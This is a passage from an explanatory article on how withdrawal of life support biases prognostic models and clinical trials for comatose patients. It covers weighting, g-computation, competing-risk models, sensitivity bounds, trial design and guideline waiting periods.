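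The method fails for the next 100 patients, admitted after the hospital began using the 5% forecast. Only 3 of them continued treatment, and 1 recovered. If the mix of injuries was the same and all three had moderate injuries, each has a weight of 13, so the estimate for the moderate group is again 13 recoveries. But no one in the severe group would have continued treatment, so the weight there would be 1 divided by zero, and the method can't give an estimate.

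A computer program may still produce an answer, because it applies weights only to treated patients and the severe group has none. Dividing the 13 recoveries by all 100 patients gives 13%, which assumes that nobody with a severe injury would have recovered. Dividing by the total of the weights, 39, gives 33%, as if severe injuries were no worse than moderate ones. Researchers can detect the problem by checking whether the weights add up to roughly the number of patients.

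### Reporting a range

Researchers can replace a single estimate with bounds, the lowest and highest values compatible with the data and their assumptions. The recovery rate in the second group of 100 is 13% if none of the 61 patients with severe injuries would have recovered, and 74% if all of them would have.

This range still relies on weighting for the moderate group. Without the weighting, we know only that 1 patient recovered, 2 did not and 97 had their care withdrawn, so the rate could be from 1% to 98%. Most doctors would accept that patients with severe injuries do no better than those with moderate ones. Adding that assumption to the weighted estimate narrows the range to 13% to 33%.

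Bounds of this kind also don't account for chance variation. The figure of 13 recoveries in the moderate group is based on one recovery among three treated patients, so one more recovery would have doubled it and one fewer would have reduced it to zero.

### An impression that nobody recorded

Weighting can give wrong estimates even when some patients of every recorded kind continue treatment. Suppose 12 of the 39 patients with moderate injuries in the first group grimaced when nurses moved them, and doctors took this as a hopeful sign, but nobody entered it in the database.

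| Patients with moderate injuries | Number | Continued treatment | Recovered | Would recover if all continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grimaced | 12 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Did not grimace | 27 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 39 | 15 | 5 | 6 |

The bottom row shows the same numbers of treated patients and recoveries as before, so weighting by severity still gives 13%. But the true rate among the 100 patients is now 6%. If the database had included the grimace, the weights would have been 1.2 and 5.4, and the estimate would have been correct. The researchers can't tell from the existing records which situation they are in.

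The error can also go the other way. Very active people may be more likely than others to have told relatives that they would not want to live with a disability. If such people are also fitter than their records suggest, the patients whose care was withdrawn may have had a better chance of recovery than those whose treatment continued.

A sensitivity analysis shows how much an unrecorded factor would matter. In the first group, doctors withdrew life support from 24 patients with moderate injuries, and weighting assumes that a third of them, or 8, would have recovered. If they would have recovered only $\delta$ times as often as the treated patients, the overall rate is

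$$(5 + 8\delta)\%$$

The estimated chance of recovery is 13% when $\delta$ is 1 and 9% when $\delta$ is 0.5. If the hospital continues treatment whenever the chance of recovery is at least 10%, its decision would change once $\delta$ fell below about 0.63. Doctors can then discuss whether their unrecorded impressions are likely to be informative enough to put $\delta$ below that value. Researchers cannot estimate $\delta$ from the records, but the expert estimates that Elmer and colleagues collected could help them choose plausible values.

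### Modelling the outcome

The other standard approach, g-computation, uses a model of recovery instead of a model of doctors' decisions. Researchers fit the model to the patients who continued treatment, use it to predict recovery for everyone, and average the predictions. In the first group, the model would predict a one-in-three chance of recovery for moderate injuries and no chance for severe ones. The average over 39 moderate and 61 severe cases is again 13%.

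Weighting and g-computation can give different estimates when researchers need a statistical model to combine many patient characteristics. Weighting then depends on a good model of who continued treatment, and g-computation depends on a good model of who recovered. For the related task of measuring a prediction model's accuracy, Boyer and colleagues suggest weighting when researchers know more about how doctors make the treatment decision or when the outcome is very rare. They suggest modelling the outcome when its causes are well understood.

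Positivity failures are harder to notice with g-computation. Suppose the hospital rates severity from 1 to 10 and never continues treatment above 6. A model fitted to patients with scores up to 6 will still give a prediction for a patient with a score of 9, by extending the trend. A straight line and a curve that fit the treated patients equally well could give very different predictions for this patient, and the hospital would have no treated patients with scores above 6 to check them against.

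The bedside tool does not need every characteristic that the researchers used. If $X^*$ is the smaller set of predictors that a doctor will enter, Boyer and colleagues show that

$$P(Y^{\text{continue}} = 1 \mid X^*) = E\big[\,P(Y = 1 \mid X, A = 1)\;\big|\;X^*\,\big]$$

In the example, $X^*$ is the worrying test result alone, while $X$ also includes severity. The inner part gives a one-third chance of recovery for moderate injuries and zero for severe ones, and averaging over everyone with the test result gives 13%. Researchers could use detailed patient notes to correct for past decisions, then build a tool that uses only a few test results. But leaving severity out of this tool would be a bad idea, because 13% is far too low for moderate injuries and too high for severe ones.

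Researchers can also combine the two models. They start with the outcome model's prediction for each patient, then use the weights to correct its errors among treated patients. Statisticians call the result doubly robust because it is accurate in large samples if either model is correct. It still needs the three assumptions, so it does not correct for unrecorded signs such as the grimace.

### Prediction under intervention

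Prediction under intervention means using a prognostic model to estimate outcomes under a specified treatment. The 2020 scoping review found two broad ways to build such a model. One adds a treatment effect measured in clinical trials to an ordinary prognostic model. The other estimates both the prognosis and the treatment effect from observational data. Researchers have to use the second approach for life support because randomly assigning patients to withdrawal would be unethical.

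Balcarcel and colleagues recommend prediction under intervention for intensive care, arguing that it prevents the feedback loops that arise when doctors respond to a model. They add that the method needs detailed, high-quality data, ideally from randomized trials, and that its assumptions may not hold in every hospital.

The coma example only partly supports their argument. Weighting the first group gives a 33% chance of recovery for moderate injuries and 0% for severe ones. A hospital with a 10% threshold would then treat all 39 patients with moderate injuries, and 13 would recover instead of 5, which would keep the forecast accurate. But the 0% forecast for severe injuries comes from only five treated patients, so the true chance could be as high as 52%. If the hospital stops treating these patients because of the forecast, no later data will correct it. Prediction under intervention can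 therefore prevent the loop only for patients whom doctors continue to treat.

Repeated decisions make the calculations harder. Suppose that half of all patients like a certain woman stay on life support past day three, and 40% of those remaining stay on it past day six. If she continues past both points, her weight is

$$\frac{1}{0.5 \times 0.4} = 5$$

A model fitted to data weighted this way is called a marginal structural model. To use one, researchers need to know what doctors had learned by the time of each decision, such as whether the woman had seizures on day five. Weights also tend to grow with every decision, so the estimate may come to depend on the few patients who stayed on life support throughout.

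### Waking, death and withdrawal as separate events

Survival analysis, which studies the time until an event, offers another way to handle these changing decisions. Shen, Elmer and Chen (2023), in *Neurological Prognostication of Post-Cardiac-Arrest Coma Patients Using EEG Data*, treat a coma as ending when the patient wakes, has life support withdrawn, or dies of another cause. These are competing risks, because whichever happens first prevents researchers from observing the others.

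The study used records of 922 patients from one hospital between 2010 and 2019, excluding patients whose life support was withdrawn for non-neurological reasons. Of these, 271 (29.4%) woke, 432 (46.9%) died after life support was withdrawn for a poor neurological prognosis, and 189 (20.5%) died of other causes. The other 30 were still in a coma when data collection ended. The predictors were 43 facts known at admission and hourly summaries of up to 12 hours of EEG, so the forecast could change as new recordings arrived.

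The models estimate a cumulative incidence function for each event, written $F_1$ for waking, $F_2$ for death from other causes and $F_3$ for withdrawal. $F_1(\Delta)$ is the chance that the patient wakes within the next $\Delta$ hours, before either of the other events. To get a forecast that doctors could use when deciding about withdrawal, Shen and colleagues calculate the chance of waking on the condition that withdrawal never happens:

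$$P_{\text{awaken}}(\Delta) = \frac{F_1(\Delta)}{F_1(\infty) + F_2(\infty)}$$

If a patient has a 20% chance of eventually waking, a 20% chance of dying of another cause and a 60% chance of having care withdrawn, setting withdrawal aside gives a 50% chance of waking.

The simplest of the three models tested, a regression method that Fine and Gray published in 1999, used only the latest hour of EEG but did at least as well as the two neural networks. For forecasts made twelve hours after admission and covering the next day, its AUC for distinguishing patients who woke from those who died of other causes was 0.92, compared with 0.90 and 0.87 for the networks.

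Shen and colleagues also tried treating withdrawal as if researchers had lost track of the patient, which left two competing events. Average AUCs fell, with the better neural network's dropping from 0.88 to 0.83 for 48-hour forecasts made six hours after admission. They conclude that modeling withdrawal as a separate event helps.

The comparison cannot show which version is better for patients whose life support was withdrawn. Shen and colleagues trained the models partly on data from these 432 patients, but calculated every AUC only on patients who woke or died of other causes. They acknowledge that this could bias the results.

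### What conditioning on continued treatment assumes

The formula estimates recovery among patients who continued treatment, which may differ from the chance of recovery if everyone had continued. Shen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which doctors withdraw life support from exactly the patients who would never wake, so all the others wake. The formula would then give every patient a 100% chance of recovery, which is useless for deciding whether to withdraw life support.

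The two quantities agree only if the predictors account for the differences between patients who continued treatment and those who did not. This is unlikely here, because the models used at most 12 hours of EEG, while doctors could also consider later recordings, brain scans and bedside examinations. The models also predicted withdrawal much worse than they predicted waking. That could be because withdrawal depends partly on chance and local habits, which would not bias the estimate, or because doctors had relevant information that the models lacked.

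Timing can cause an error even if doctors choose patients for withdrawal at random. Suppose 20 of 100 similar patients die of other causes within two days. On day three, doctors withdraw life support from a random 40 of the remaining 80. Of the 40 who continue, 20 wake on day five and 20 die of other causes. If all had continued, 40 of the original 100 would have woken. But at admission the formula gives

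$$\frac{0.20}{0.20 + 0.40} \approx 33\%$$

This estimate of recovery is too low because it includes all the early deaths, while half of the patients who would have woken had already died after withdrawal by day five. Treating withdrawal as loss to follow-up would give the correct 40% in this example, although that approach had the lower AUCs in the hospital data.

Shen and colleagues suggest an alternative for future work. They assume that a fixed share $\alpha$ of patients whose life support was withdrawn would otherwise have woken, which gives

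$$P(\text{waking within } \Delta) = F_1(\Delta) + \alpha F_3(\Delta)$$

Let $\alpha$ be the share of patients whose care was withdrawn who would have recovered if it had continued. The paper states that nobody can estimate $\alpha$ from the data, so it shows the forecast for values from 0 to 1. In the coma example, which has 80 such patients, $\alpha$ is 10%.

Even if a single value of $\alpha$ is right on average, it can be wrong for every patient. With $\alpha$ at 10%, the formula predicts a 19% chance of recovery for patients with moderate injuries, whose true chance is 33%, and a 9% chance for patients with severe injuries, whose true chance is zero. Researchers would do better to let $\alpha$ vary with severity, though they would then have to choose more unknown values.

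### Withdrawal in clinical trials

Withdrawal can also distort the results of trials that test other treatments. Callaway and colleagues examined this in *Estimating bias from withdrawal of life sustaining treatment in clinical trials* (2025) by reanalysing ALPS. This double-blind trial tested two heart-rhythm drugs, amiodarone and lidocaine, during cardiac arrests outside hospital that had not responded to electric shocks. Kudenchuk, Brown and colleagues originally reported in *Amiodarone, Lidocaine, or Placebo in Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* that neither drug significantly improved survival or neurological outcome.

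*Young ERC Resuscitation Science Masterclass Journal Club article* (Santos-Miranda, Glassl and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the new analysis, in which doctors withdrew life support from 14% of patients given amiodarone, 14.5% of those given lidocaine and 10.8% of those given placebo. The odds of withdrawal were 1.35 times as high with amiodarone as with placebo (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.76) and 1.41 times as high with lidocaine (1.08 to 1.83). Among patients who reached hospital, nearly 94% of those whose life support was withdrawn died, compared with 28% of the others.

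The doctors did not know which drug each patient had received, but a drug could still have affected withdrawal indirectly. For example, if it restarted more hearts, more comatose patients would have reached intensive care, where doctors could later withdraw life support. Those withdrawals would have erased some of the drug's benefit before the trial measured survival.

Callaway and colleagues calculated the drugs' effects under several assumptions about the patients who died after withdrawal. They used pessimistic and optimistic bounds, models that filled in the missing outcomes, inverse probability weighting and a doubly robust version of that weighting. The estimated benefits were consistently larger than in the original analysis, especially for amiodarone.

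As a rough estimate, if the withdrawal rates cover everyone enrolled, 94% of the patients whose care was withdrawn died in each group, and half of these deaths were avoidable, continued treatment would have raised survival by about 6.6 percentage points in the amiodarone group and 5.1 points in the placebo group. That would add 1.5 points to the drug's apparent benefit. But this extra benefit could vanish if fewer than half of these deaths were avoidable in the amiodarone group, so the reanalysis does not establish that amiodarone works.

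Santos-Miranda and colleagues also warn against simply adding withdrawal of care to a regression as another predictor. Care is withdrawn after the drug is given, and withdrawal may be one of the ways the drug affects survival. Adjusting for it can remove part of the effect researchers want to measure, and can introduce bias if unrecorded factors influence both withdrawal and death.

Even when doctors mistakenly withdraw life support at the same rate in both groups of a trial, a treatment's benefit can look smaller than it is. Suppose 60% of patients would have a good outcome with a new treatment and 50% without it. If doctors withdraw life support from a tenth of the patients who would have had a good outcome in each group, the rates fall to 54% and 45%, and the benefit shrinks from 10 points to 9. *Reporting practices and impact of withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment on outcomes* (Taran,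 Singh and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in simulated blinded trials of treatments for brain injury. In simulations where doctors knew who had received the treatment and were slower to withdraw life support from those patients, the benefit could also look larger than it was.

In simulations by Taran and colleagues, withdrawal reversed the statistical conclusion in a median of 22.1% of trials. This figure may overstate the problem because each trial had an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit or harm, so about a fifth would have missed it even without mistaken withdrawals. Weighting reduced the bias, but they tested it without individual patients' characteristics, which would be essential in practice.

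Few trials publish enough information for a reanalysis like the one by Callaway and colleagues. Of 69 brain-injury trials that Taran and colleagues reviewed, 17 reported how often doctors withdrew life support, 10 gave the reasons and 9 gave the timing. Only 7, all in cardiac arrest patients, had standard rules for making a prognosis before withdrawal. A model that uses treatment effects from trials that don't publish this information may be biased as a result, by an amount nobody can estimate.

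### Learning from places that rarely withdraw

Developers can avoid much of the problem of missing outcomes by training a model on data from places where most patients stay on life support. The studies that matched patients with others in South Korea and Italy used such data to estimate how often withdrawal prevented recovery, and the same data could be used to train a prognostic model.

Suppose a hospital that never withdraws life support has treated 100 patients with the worrying test result. Of these, 60 had moderate injuries and 20 of them recovered, while none of the 40 with severe injuries did. The overall recovery rate is 20%. Applying this rate directly to the original hospital would be too optimistic, because 61% of its patients have severe injuries. Applying the rate for each group to the original hospital's mix of patients gives

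$$0.39 \times \frac{20}{60} + 0.61 \times \frac{0}{40} = 13\%$$

The new data also cover the severe group, where data were missing. None of the 40 patients recovered, but the true recovery rate could still be as high as 9%, which would raise the overall rate to about 18%. That is far below the upper bound of 74% from the original hospital's second group of patients.

The calculation assumes that patients with the same recorded characteristics recover equally often in both hospitals when treatment continues. This would be false if one hospital had better intensive care or rehabilitation, or if the two hospitals defined severe injury differently. Where doctors cannot easily stop life support, they may be less willing to start it for the patients who seem worst off. The patients who reach intensive care there would then have a better chance of recovery than patients with the same recorded characteristics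 elsewhere.

Even where withdrawal is uncommon, doctors may be selective about which patients they withdraw life support from. In *Eleven-year retrospective study characterizing patients with severe brain damage*, families asked doctors to stop life support in 50 cases, and doctors did so in 19. If the doctors agreed mainly when they thought the patient had no chance of recovery, the patients who stayed on life support would be a selected group, though a much larger one than in a hospital that grants most requests.

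Data from many countries can help with positivity, because the kinds of patients who never continue treatment in one hospital may continue it in another. *Decisions to withdraw or withhold life-sustaining therapies* uses two studies of ventilated patients from 40 countries. Taran and colleagues list centre, country, region, health insurance, religious beliefs and chronic illness among the influences on withdrawal. Some of these, such as religion, may have little effect on recovery, but chronic illness clearly can affect it, so researchers have to adjust for chronic illness when they compare places.

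Trials that ban withdrawal for a poor prognosis in the first 72 hours also help with positivity. *Continuous deep sedation versus minimal sedation after cardiac arrest and resuscitation (SED‐CARE)* describes one such trial, which allows exceptions for an advance directive, advanced illness such as widespread cancer, and irreversible failure of several organs. These trials should provide good data on who wakes in the first three days, but doctors may withdraw life support afterwards, so later recoveries can still go unobserved.

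The table compares the methods. Those that use local records also need researchers to know which patients died after withdrawal.

| Method | Data needed | Key assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse probability weighting | Everything that influenced both the decision and recovery, with some treated patients of every kind | The model of doctors' decisions is right, and nothing important is missing | A few patients with very large weights determine the answer |
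| G-computation | The same | The model of recovery is right, and nothing important is missing | It extrapolates to patients whom nobody treated, often without warning |
| Doubly robust estimation | The same | At least one of the two models is right, and nothing important is missing | An unrecorded impression biases both models |
| Competing-risk model that conditions on continued treatment | The time of each waking, death and withdrawal | Patients who continued show what would have happened to similar patients who did not | It can misjudge patients who wake late, or whom doctors chose using later information |
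| Sensitivity analysis | Recorded outcomes and a plausible range for the unknown recovery rate | The true value lies within that range | The range may reflect the same pessimism as the withdrawals |
| Bounds | Recorded outcomes | Few or none | The range may be too wide to guide a decision |
| Training where withdrawal is rare | Comparable predictors and outcomes from such places | Similar patients recover equally often in both places | Differences in care or admission change the chance of recovery |

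## Testing a model and limiting premature withdrawal

Someone has to test the model before families hear its forecasts, whichever method developers use to estimate recovery under continued treatment. The usual test compares forecasts with recorded outcomes, but if doctors withdraw life support after a pessimistic forecast, the patient's death makes the forecast look correct.

### An error rate of zero

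Studies of prognostic tests usually report a false positive rate, the share of patients with a good outcome for whom the test had predicted a poor one. *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest* lists five findings for which most studies report a rate of 0%: a severely suppressed EEG, no brain response to nerve stimulation, prolonged generalized muscle jerks, absent pupil and corneal reflexes, and widespread damage on MRI.

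A false positive rate of zero may mean that nobody with the finding could have recovered, or that doctors withdrew life support from everyone with the finding who could have. Suppose a hospital treats 200 comatose patients, 40 of whom have lost both reflexes. With continued treatment, 3 of the 40 and 77 of the other 160 would recover, so the true false positive rate is 3 in 80, or 3.8%. If doctors withdraw life support from all 40, the recorded rate is 0 in 77, with a 95% confidence interval that extends to 4.7%. Pooling ten such hospitals gives 0 in 770 and narrows the interval so that it ends at 0.5%, which excludes the true rate.

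The American Heart Association's *Part 11* (2025), its guideline on care after cardiac arrest, warns that this bias affects many published studies and rates the overall certainty of the evidence as low. It reports that the false positive rate for absent pupil reflexes ranged from 0 to 52% across 27 studies and tended to be higher in studies that tested patients earlier. For muscle jerks of unspecified type, the rate was as high as 22%.

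A recovery rate of zero is more convincing when many patients with the finding stayed on life support long enough to have had a chance to wake. None of the 413 Korean and Italian patients with two or more unfavourable signs recovered to independence, so this is better evidence than many zero rates from hospitals that withdraw life support early.

### Testing known and unknown outcomes separately

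Prognostic models have the same problem. Shen and colleagues respond by testing each model separately on patients with known and unknown outcomes. Of their 2,497 patients, 1,068 were "certain" cases, who had recovered, remained in a coma or vegetative state, or met the criteria for brain death. They classed the other 1,429 as "uncertain" because doctors had withdrawn life support or the patients had organ failure or another cardiac arrest.

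For the certain cases, Shen and colleagues calculated the AUC and the Brier score, which is lower when the predicted probabilities are more accurate. For the uncertain cases, they measured the average gap between the model's forecast and the expert panel's estimates.

They turned those estimates into numbers by taking the top of each range an expert chose, using 75% for "more likely than not", and averaging the results for each patient. If three experts chose "no chance", "above 1% and up to 5%" and "above 5% and up to 10%", the patient's target is the average of 0%, 5% and 10%, which is 5%. Using the middle or bottom of each range instead changed the average gaps by at most about 3 percentage points and left the main comparisons the same.

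Their neural network learns from both groups by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{certain}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{experts}}$$

The first term measures the model's error on known outcomes, and the second is the average squared difference from the experts' targets. Developers can adjust $\lambda$, which sets how much the experts' estimates count, and $\omega$, a weight inside the first term that makes each known poor outcome count as much as $\omega$ good ones. Shen and colleagues trained 42 versions, with $\lambda$ from 0 to 4 and $\omega$ from 1 to 32. For comparison, they trained standard models, including XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

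| Model | AUC, certain cases | Brier score, certain cases | Average gap from experts, uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, certain cases only | 0.871 | 0.120 | 40.5 points |
| XGBoost, experts' averages as labels | 0.878 | 0.173 | 16.4 points |
| XGBoost, uncertain cases labelled as not recovering | 0.873 | 0.193 | 14.0 points |
| Neural network, certain cases only ($\omega=1$, $\lambda=0$) | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41.0 points |
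| Neural network, moderate adjustment ($\omega=8$, $\lambda=0.5$) | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12.2 points |
| Neural network, strong adjustment ($\omega=32$, $\lambda=4$) | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5.3 points |

The AUC barely changes from row to row. In general, the closer a model's predictions are to the experts' on the uncertain cases, the less accurate its probabilities are for the certain ones. Shen and colleagues conclude that developers should openly choose a point on this trade-off based on the harm each kind of error would do.

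Part of the trade-off follows directly from the weight $\omega$. If a patient's true chance of recovery is $p$, a model that fits the weighted data perfectly will predict

$$\frac{p}{p + \omega(1-p)}$$

A true chance of 50% becomes 11% when $\omega$ is 8 and 3% when it is 32, before the experts' estimates have any effect. But the XGBoost models show the same pattern without such a weight, so the weight cannot be the whole explanation.

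Another likely cause is that the models had only nine predictors, such as age, heart rhythm and an early test of movement, while the experts could look at scans and EEGs. Of two patients with the same nine values, one may have recovered while every expert considered the other hopeless. The model gives both the same forecast, so moving it closer to the experts' opinion makes it less accurate for the patient who recovered. Better predictors might remove some of the conflict, and Shen and colleagues suggest adding continuous EEG and the use of drugs that support blood pressure.

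### Do the experts pass on their pessimism?

The experts trained in hospitals where withdrawal of care hid most mistaken pessimistic forecasts. If the experts are too pessimistic, a model that agrees with them will be too. Shen and colleagues answer that they use the estimates as a record of what experts believe, and that closer agreement does not mean a model is more accurate. They also acknowledge that their data come from one hospital, whose practices may have influenced the results.

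This answer is fair, but their own figures make the problem look worse than they suggest. XGBoost agreed more closely with the experts when they labelled every uncertain patient as someone who would not have recovered than when they trained it on the experts' averages. The same was true of the other two kinds of standard model they tried. So a developer who picks the standard model with the smallest gap from the experts will choose one that assumes every withdrawal was correct, which the experts rejected for many patients.

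Low forecasts score well on this measure because most of the experts' estimates were at or below 1%. A model can therefore score well on average while forecasting poorly for the patients who matter most here, the 225 for whom every expert put the chance of recovery above 1%. The strongly adjusted network lowered their forecasts towards 1% along with everyone else's, while the moderately adjusted network kept them more distinct from other patients' forecasts. Checking these patients separately, as Shen and colleagues did, is more informative than the average gap.

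Separate testing can still reveal an important failure. The network trained only on the certain cases gave many of the uncertain patients about the same chance of recovery as patients who had recovered. Even if the experts were somewhat too pessimistic, that would be unlikely to explain a gap of 41 points. The usual AUC did not reveal this problem.

### A trial of the model in use

Testing a model on old records cannot show how doctors will act on its forecasts. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend cluster-randomized trials, in which researchers randomly assign whole hospitals, units or teams to use a model or continue without it. Randomizing individual patients would work less well, because a doctor who sees the model's forecast for one patient may apply what they learned to the next.

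Such a trial avoids the problem of missing labels, because nobody needs to know whether a particular patient who died after withdrawal would have recovered. If enough hospitals take part, the two groups of patients should be similar at the start, so a difference in survival or recovery is an effect of the model.

Accuracy alone would be a dangerous measure of success, since a model's AUC can rise because patients with a poor forecast are dying. Researchers should also measure survival, functional recovery after several months, and the rate, timing and reasons for withdrawals. The withdrawal rate would give the earliest warning. The table shows how much earlier for the coma example, in which a 5% forecast raised withdrawals among patients with the worrying test result from 80% to 97%. It gives the number of patients each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

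| Measure | Without the model | With the model | Patients needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal, patients with the test result | 80% | 97% | About 50 |
| Recovery, patients with the test result | 5% | 1% | About 280 |
| Recovery, all comatose patients | 42.5% | 40.5% | About 9,500 |

These numbers are too low for a cluster trial, because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. With $m$ patients per hospital and a correlation of $\rho$ between their outcomes, researchers must multiply the number of patients by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. For 100 patients per hospital and a correlation of 0.02, this factor is almost 3, which raises the last figure to about 28,000 patients per group. The correction for withdrawal would probably be larger, since hospitals' withdrawal practices differ so much.

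A change in the withdrawal rate is a warning, but does not show whether the model did harm. If withdrawals rise, more patients may have died who would have recovered, or fewer may have spent weeks dying on a ventilator. A fall could mean more recoveries or more survivors in a state they would have refused. Distinguishing these possibilities requires both the later outcomes and what is known of the patients' wishes.

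A trial measures only how a model changes outcomes compared with current practice. If doctors in the comparison hospitals already withdraw life support from everyone with a certain finding, a model that recommends the same will appear harmless, even if some of those patients could recover.

### Cost and ethics

Balcarcel and colleagues acknowledge that such trials are often expensive, hard to organize or unethical, and that a model may be out of date by the time the results appear. For example, TEMP-CARE, a current trial comparing ways of controlling fever after cardiac arrest, aims to enrol 3,500 patients to detect a fall in deaths from 60% to 54.4%. It began randomizing patients in August 2023, and the last follow-up is expected in 2026 or 2027 under its protocol. It is one of three linked trials in a project planned to run from 2022 to 2027, according to The George Institute's *STEPCARE*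 (2026).

The main ethical objection to a trial is that some patients might die because their hospital was assigned to use the model. Hospitals that adopt a model without a trial expose their patients to the same risk, with no comparison group to reveal it. Balcarcel and colleagues criticize the rush to build models into electronic records as if doing so carried no risk. The risk of untested adoption is a good reason to hold a trial before wider use, but not to test a model that its developers already have reason to think is too pessimistic. As in TEMP-CARE, an independent committee should monitor the trial and be able to recommend stopping it. The committee should see withdrawal rates as well as deaths.

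Some doctors expect such a trial to find little effect. May Hua, an anaesthesiologist at Columbia University, notes in *Ethical Considerations Involving Timing of Decision to Withdraw Life-Sustaining Therapy* that existing scores routinely predict an 80 to 90% risk of death without changing whether families want withdrawal. She doubts that an AI forecast would change their minds either. She may be right about families, but a forecast can also influence the doctor who advises them. Researchers should therefore record how often doctors looked at the forecast and whether they followed it. Otherwise, if a model has no effect, the researchers will not know why.

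### Assigning forecasts at random

A trial of this kind tests one finished model. Gower-Winter and Krempl propose assigning predictions at random before anyone deploys a model, to find out whether predictions affect outcomes in a given setting at all. The assignment must be random because patients with a poor forecast from a doctor or a model will usually do worse anyway, so simply comparing them with other patients would suggest an effect even where there was none.

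One version of the paper's theory fits life support fairly well. It assumes that a prediction changes the outcome only when it is wrong, as when a patient who could have survived receives only palliative care. The more deaths a pessimistic forecast causes, the fewer patients are needed to detect its effect. Suppose that 13% of patients with the worrying test result recover after a hopeful forecast, because doctors treat them all, and 1% recover after a pessimistic one. By the paper's formula, about 35 patients per group would give a roughly even chance of detecting this difference, but about 4 of the 35 patients randomly assigned the pessimistic forecast would die when they could have recovered.

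When the effect is small, the test may need more cases than anyone can provide. Gower-Winter and Krempl call these situations "regions of indistinguishability". They found no dataset made for studying the question, so they tried the method on records from a fashion website that had placed recommended items at random positions on the page. Position appeared to affect clicks in the men's section, but even with samples of 100,000, the test detected this only about half the time.

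The method has two other weaknesses for intensive care. It measures only the average effect, so it may detect nothing if forecasts shorten treatment for some patients and prolong it for others. Gower-Winter and Krempl accept that a negative result cannot rule out an effect. They also did not study outcomes that take a long time to appear, such as recovery six months after a head injury.

A hospital could test whether a model's forecasts affect withdrawal of care by randomly choosing whether doctors see them, as SUPPORT did with groups of doctors. The researchers could count withdrawals within days. This would be safer than showing doctors random forecasts because nobody would receive a false one. Random forecasts would be acceptable only for invented patients.

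Gower-Winter and Krempl conclude from the limits of their method that it may be inappropriate to deploy a model when its predictions may have subtle effects and testing for them is too costly or unethical, unless another method can detect them. In decisions about life support, that would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the model.

### Reporting and regulation

Current rules do not require this kind of proof. Under TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for papers on prediction models, developers should describe the treatments patients received, where relevant, and how the analysis accounted for them. According to Balcarcel and colleagues, the checklist does not require developers to report how predictions and the treatments that follow might affect the model's performance in use. A developer who does not count withdrawal of care as a treatment could complete the checklist without reporting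 how many deaths followed it.

Balcarcel and colleagues also point out that regulators have traditionally assumed that a medical device stays the same after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration can now authorize planned updates to AI devices in advance if manufacturers explain how they will develop and test the updates. If those tests use ordinary outcome records, every update could pass in the coma example, where the forecast fell from 5% to 1% and then to 0%.

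The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses feedback more directly. For high-risk systems that keep learning after release, it requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. A score that stays fixed until its developers refit it years later may not count as such a system, although the same loop can occur.

Balcarcel and colleagues want future rules to include real-time auditing, regular recalibration and surveillance after deployment. Recalibration would be a mistake unless developers also account for withdrawals, because recalibration turned a 5% forecast into a 1% forecast. An audit that tracks withdrawals would be more useful than one that tracks only accuracy.

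### How long to wait

Hospitals can limit the harm from a wrong forecast, whether it comes from a model or a doctor, by controlling when and how it can lead to withdrawal of care. They can do this without waiting for better models or new regulations.

The American and European guidelines of 2025 both set a minimum wait of 72 hours. The European guideline counts from the restart of the heart, while the American Heart Association counts from the time the patient is at normal temperature and off sedatives. For cooled patients, the American wait usually ends at least five days after the arrest, so a patient whom European doctors could assess on day three might have to wait until day five in the United States. The difference is smaller in practice because the European guideline also tells doctors to rule out sedation and other causes of a misleading result, according to *The neurological phoenix*,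 a review.

Patients may clear sedatives slowly after a cardiac arrest, and an injured brain may be more sensitive to them, so a sedated patient can look much worse than she is. *European Resuscitation Council and European Society of Intensive Care Medicine Guidelines 2025* (Nolan, Sandroni and colleagues, 2025) advises doctors to use short-acting sedatives and pause them daily, which may allow an earlier and more reliable examination.

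The American guideline allows earlier decisions when, for example, the patient's wishes are clear, another illness is the reason for the decision, or the injury is plainly not survivable. It also says that early withdrawal for a presumed poor neurological prognosis "remains frequent". A separate American guideline for brain haemorrhage advises against withdrawal in at least the first 48 hours.

Some researchers enroll a patient only if the patient's representative intends to delay withdrawal of life support. ICECAP, a trial of cooling after cardiac arrest, required the representative to consent and to say they intended to continue life support for at least 96 hours, according to Critical Care Reviews. This prevents many early withdrawals, but it selects families who are willing to wait. The trial randomized 1,158 of 14,538 adults admitted alive, although it had many other reasons for excluding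 patients. Its patients may therefore be a poor guide to recovery among other patients.

### Tests that agree

A second safeguard is to require more than one sign of severe brain damage. Under the American guideline, doctors should never rely on a single finding. The European guideline requires at least two of six signs before doctors call a poor outcome likely. According to *A Critical Review on Misleading Evidence in Cardiac Arrest Trials*, the German Society of Neurology requires three signs, but for the stronger conclusion that treatment is futile.

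Requiring two of six tests to indicate severe damage is less strict than it sounds. Suppose each test wrongly indicates severe damage in 5% of patients who would recover, and the errors are independent. Two particular tests would both be wrong in 0.25% of these patients, but if doctors do all six, at least two would be wrong in 3.3%. Requiring three lowers this to 0.2%. If each test is wrong in only 1% of these patients, at least two of the six would be wrong in 0.15%.

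In practice, errors in different tests are not independent, since heavy sedation can suppress the reflexes and the EEG at once. Two signs may therefore reflect a single mistake. Still, none of the Korean and Italian patients with two signs recovered, which suggests that the rule works well when doctors apply it properly. A stricter rule would protect more patients from a mistaken forecast but leave more with an indeterminate prognosis. Many tests already miss most of the patients who will do badly. Absent pupil and corneal reflexes, for instance, identify only about 20% of them.

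A prognostic model should not count as one of the two signs if it uses the same findings as the other sign. When a model predicts a poor outcome mainly because of a bad EEG, the prediction and the EEG are a single piece of evidence.

### How well hospitals follow the rules

In the two temperature trials that Lagebrant and colleagues studied, nearly two in five patients who had life support withdrawn had fewer than two recorded signs, even though the trials had a formal assessment. Ordinary practice can be further from the guideline. *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication* reports that doctors had documented at least two signs supporting withdrawal for 14 of 39 patients (35.9%) before the hospital began measuring the nerve-cell protein in its own laboratory. Afterward, the share rose to 19 of 30 (63.3%).

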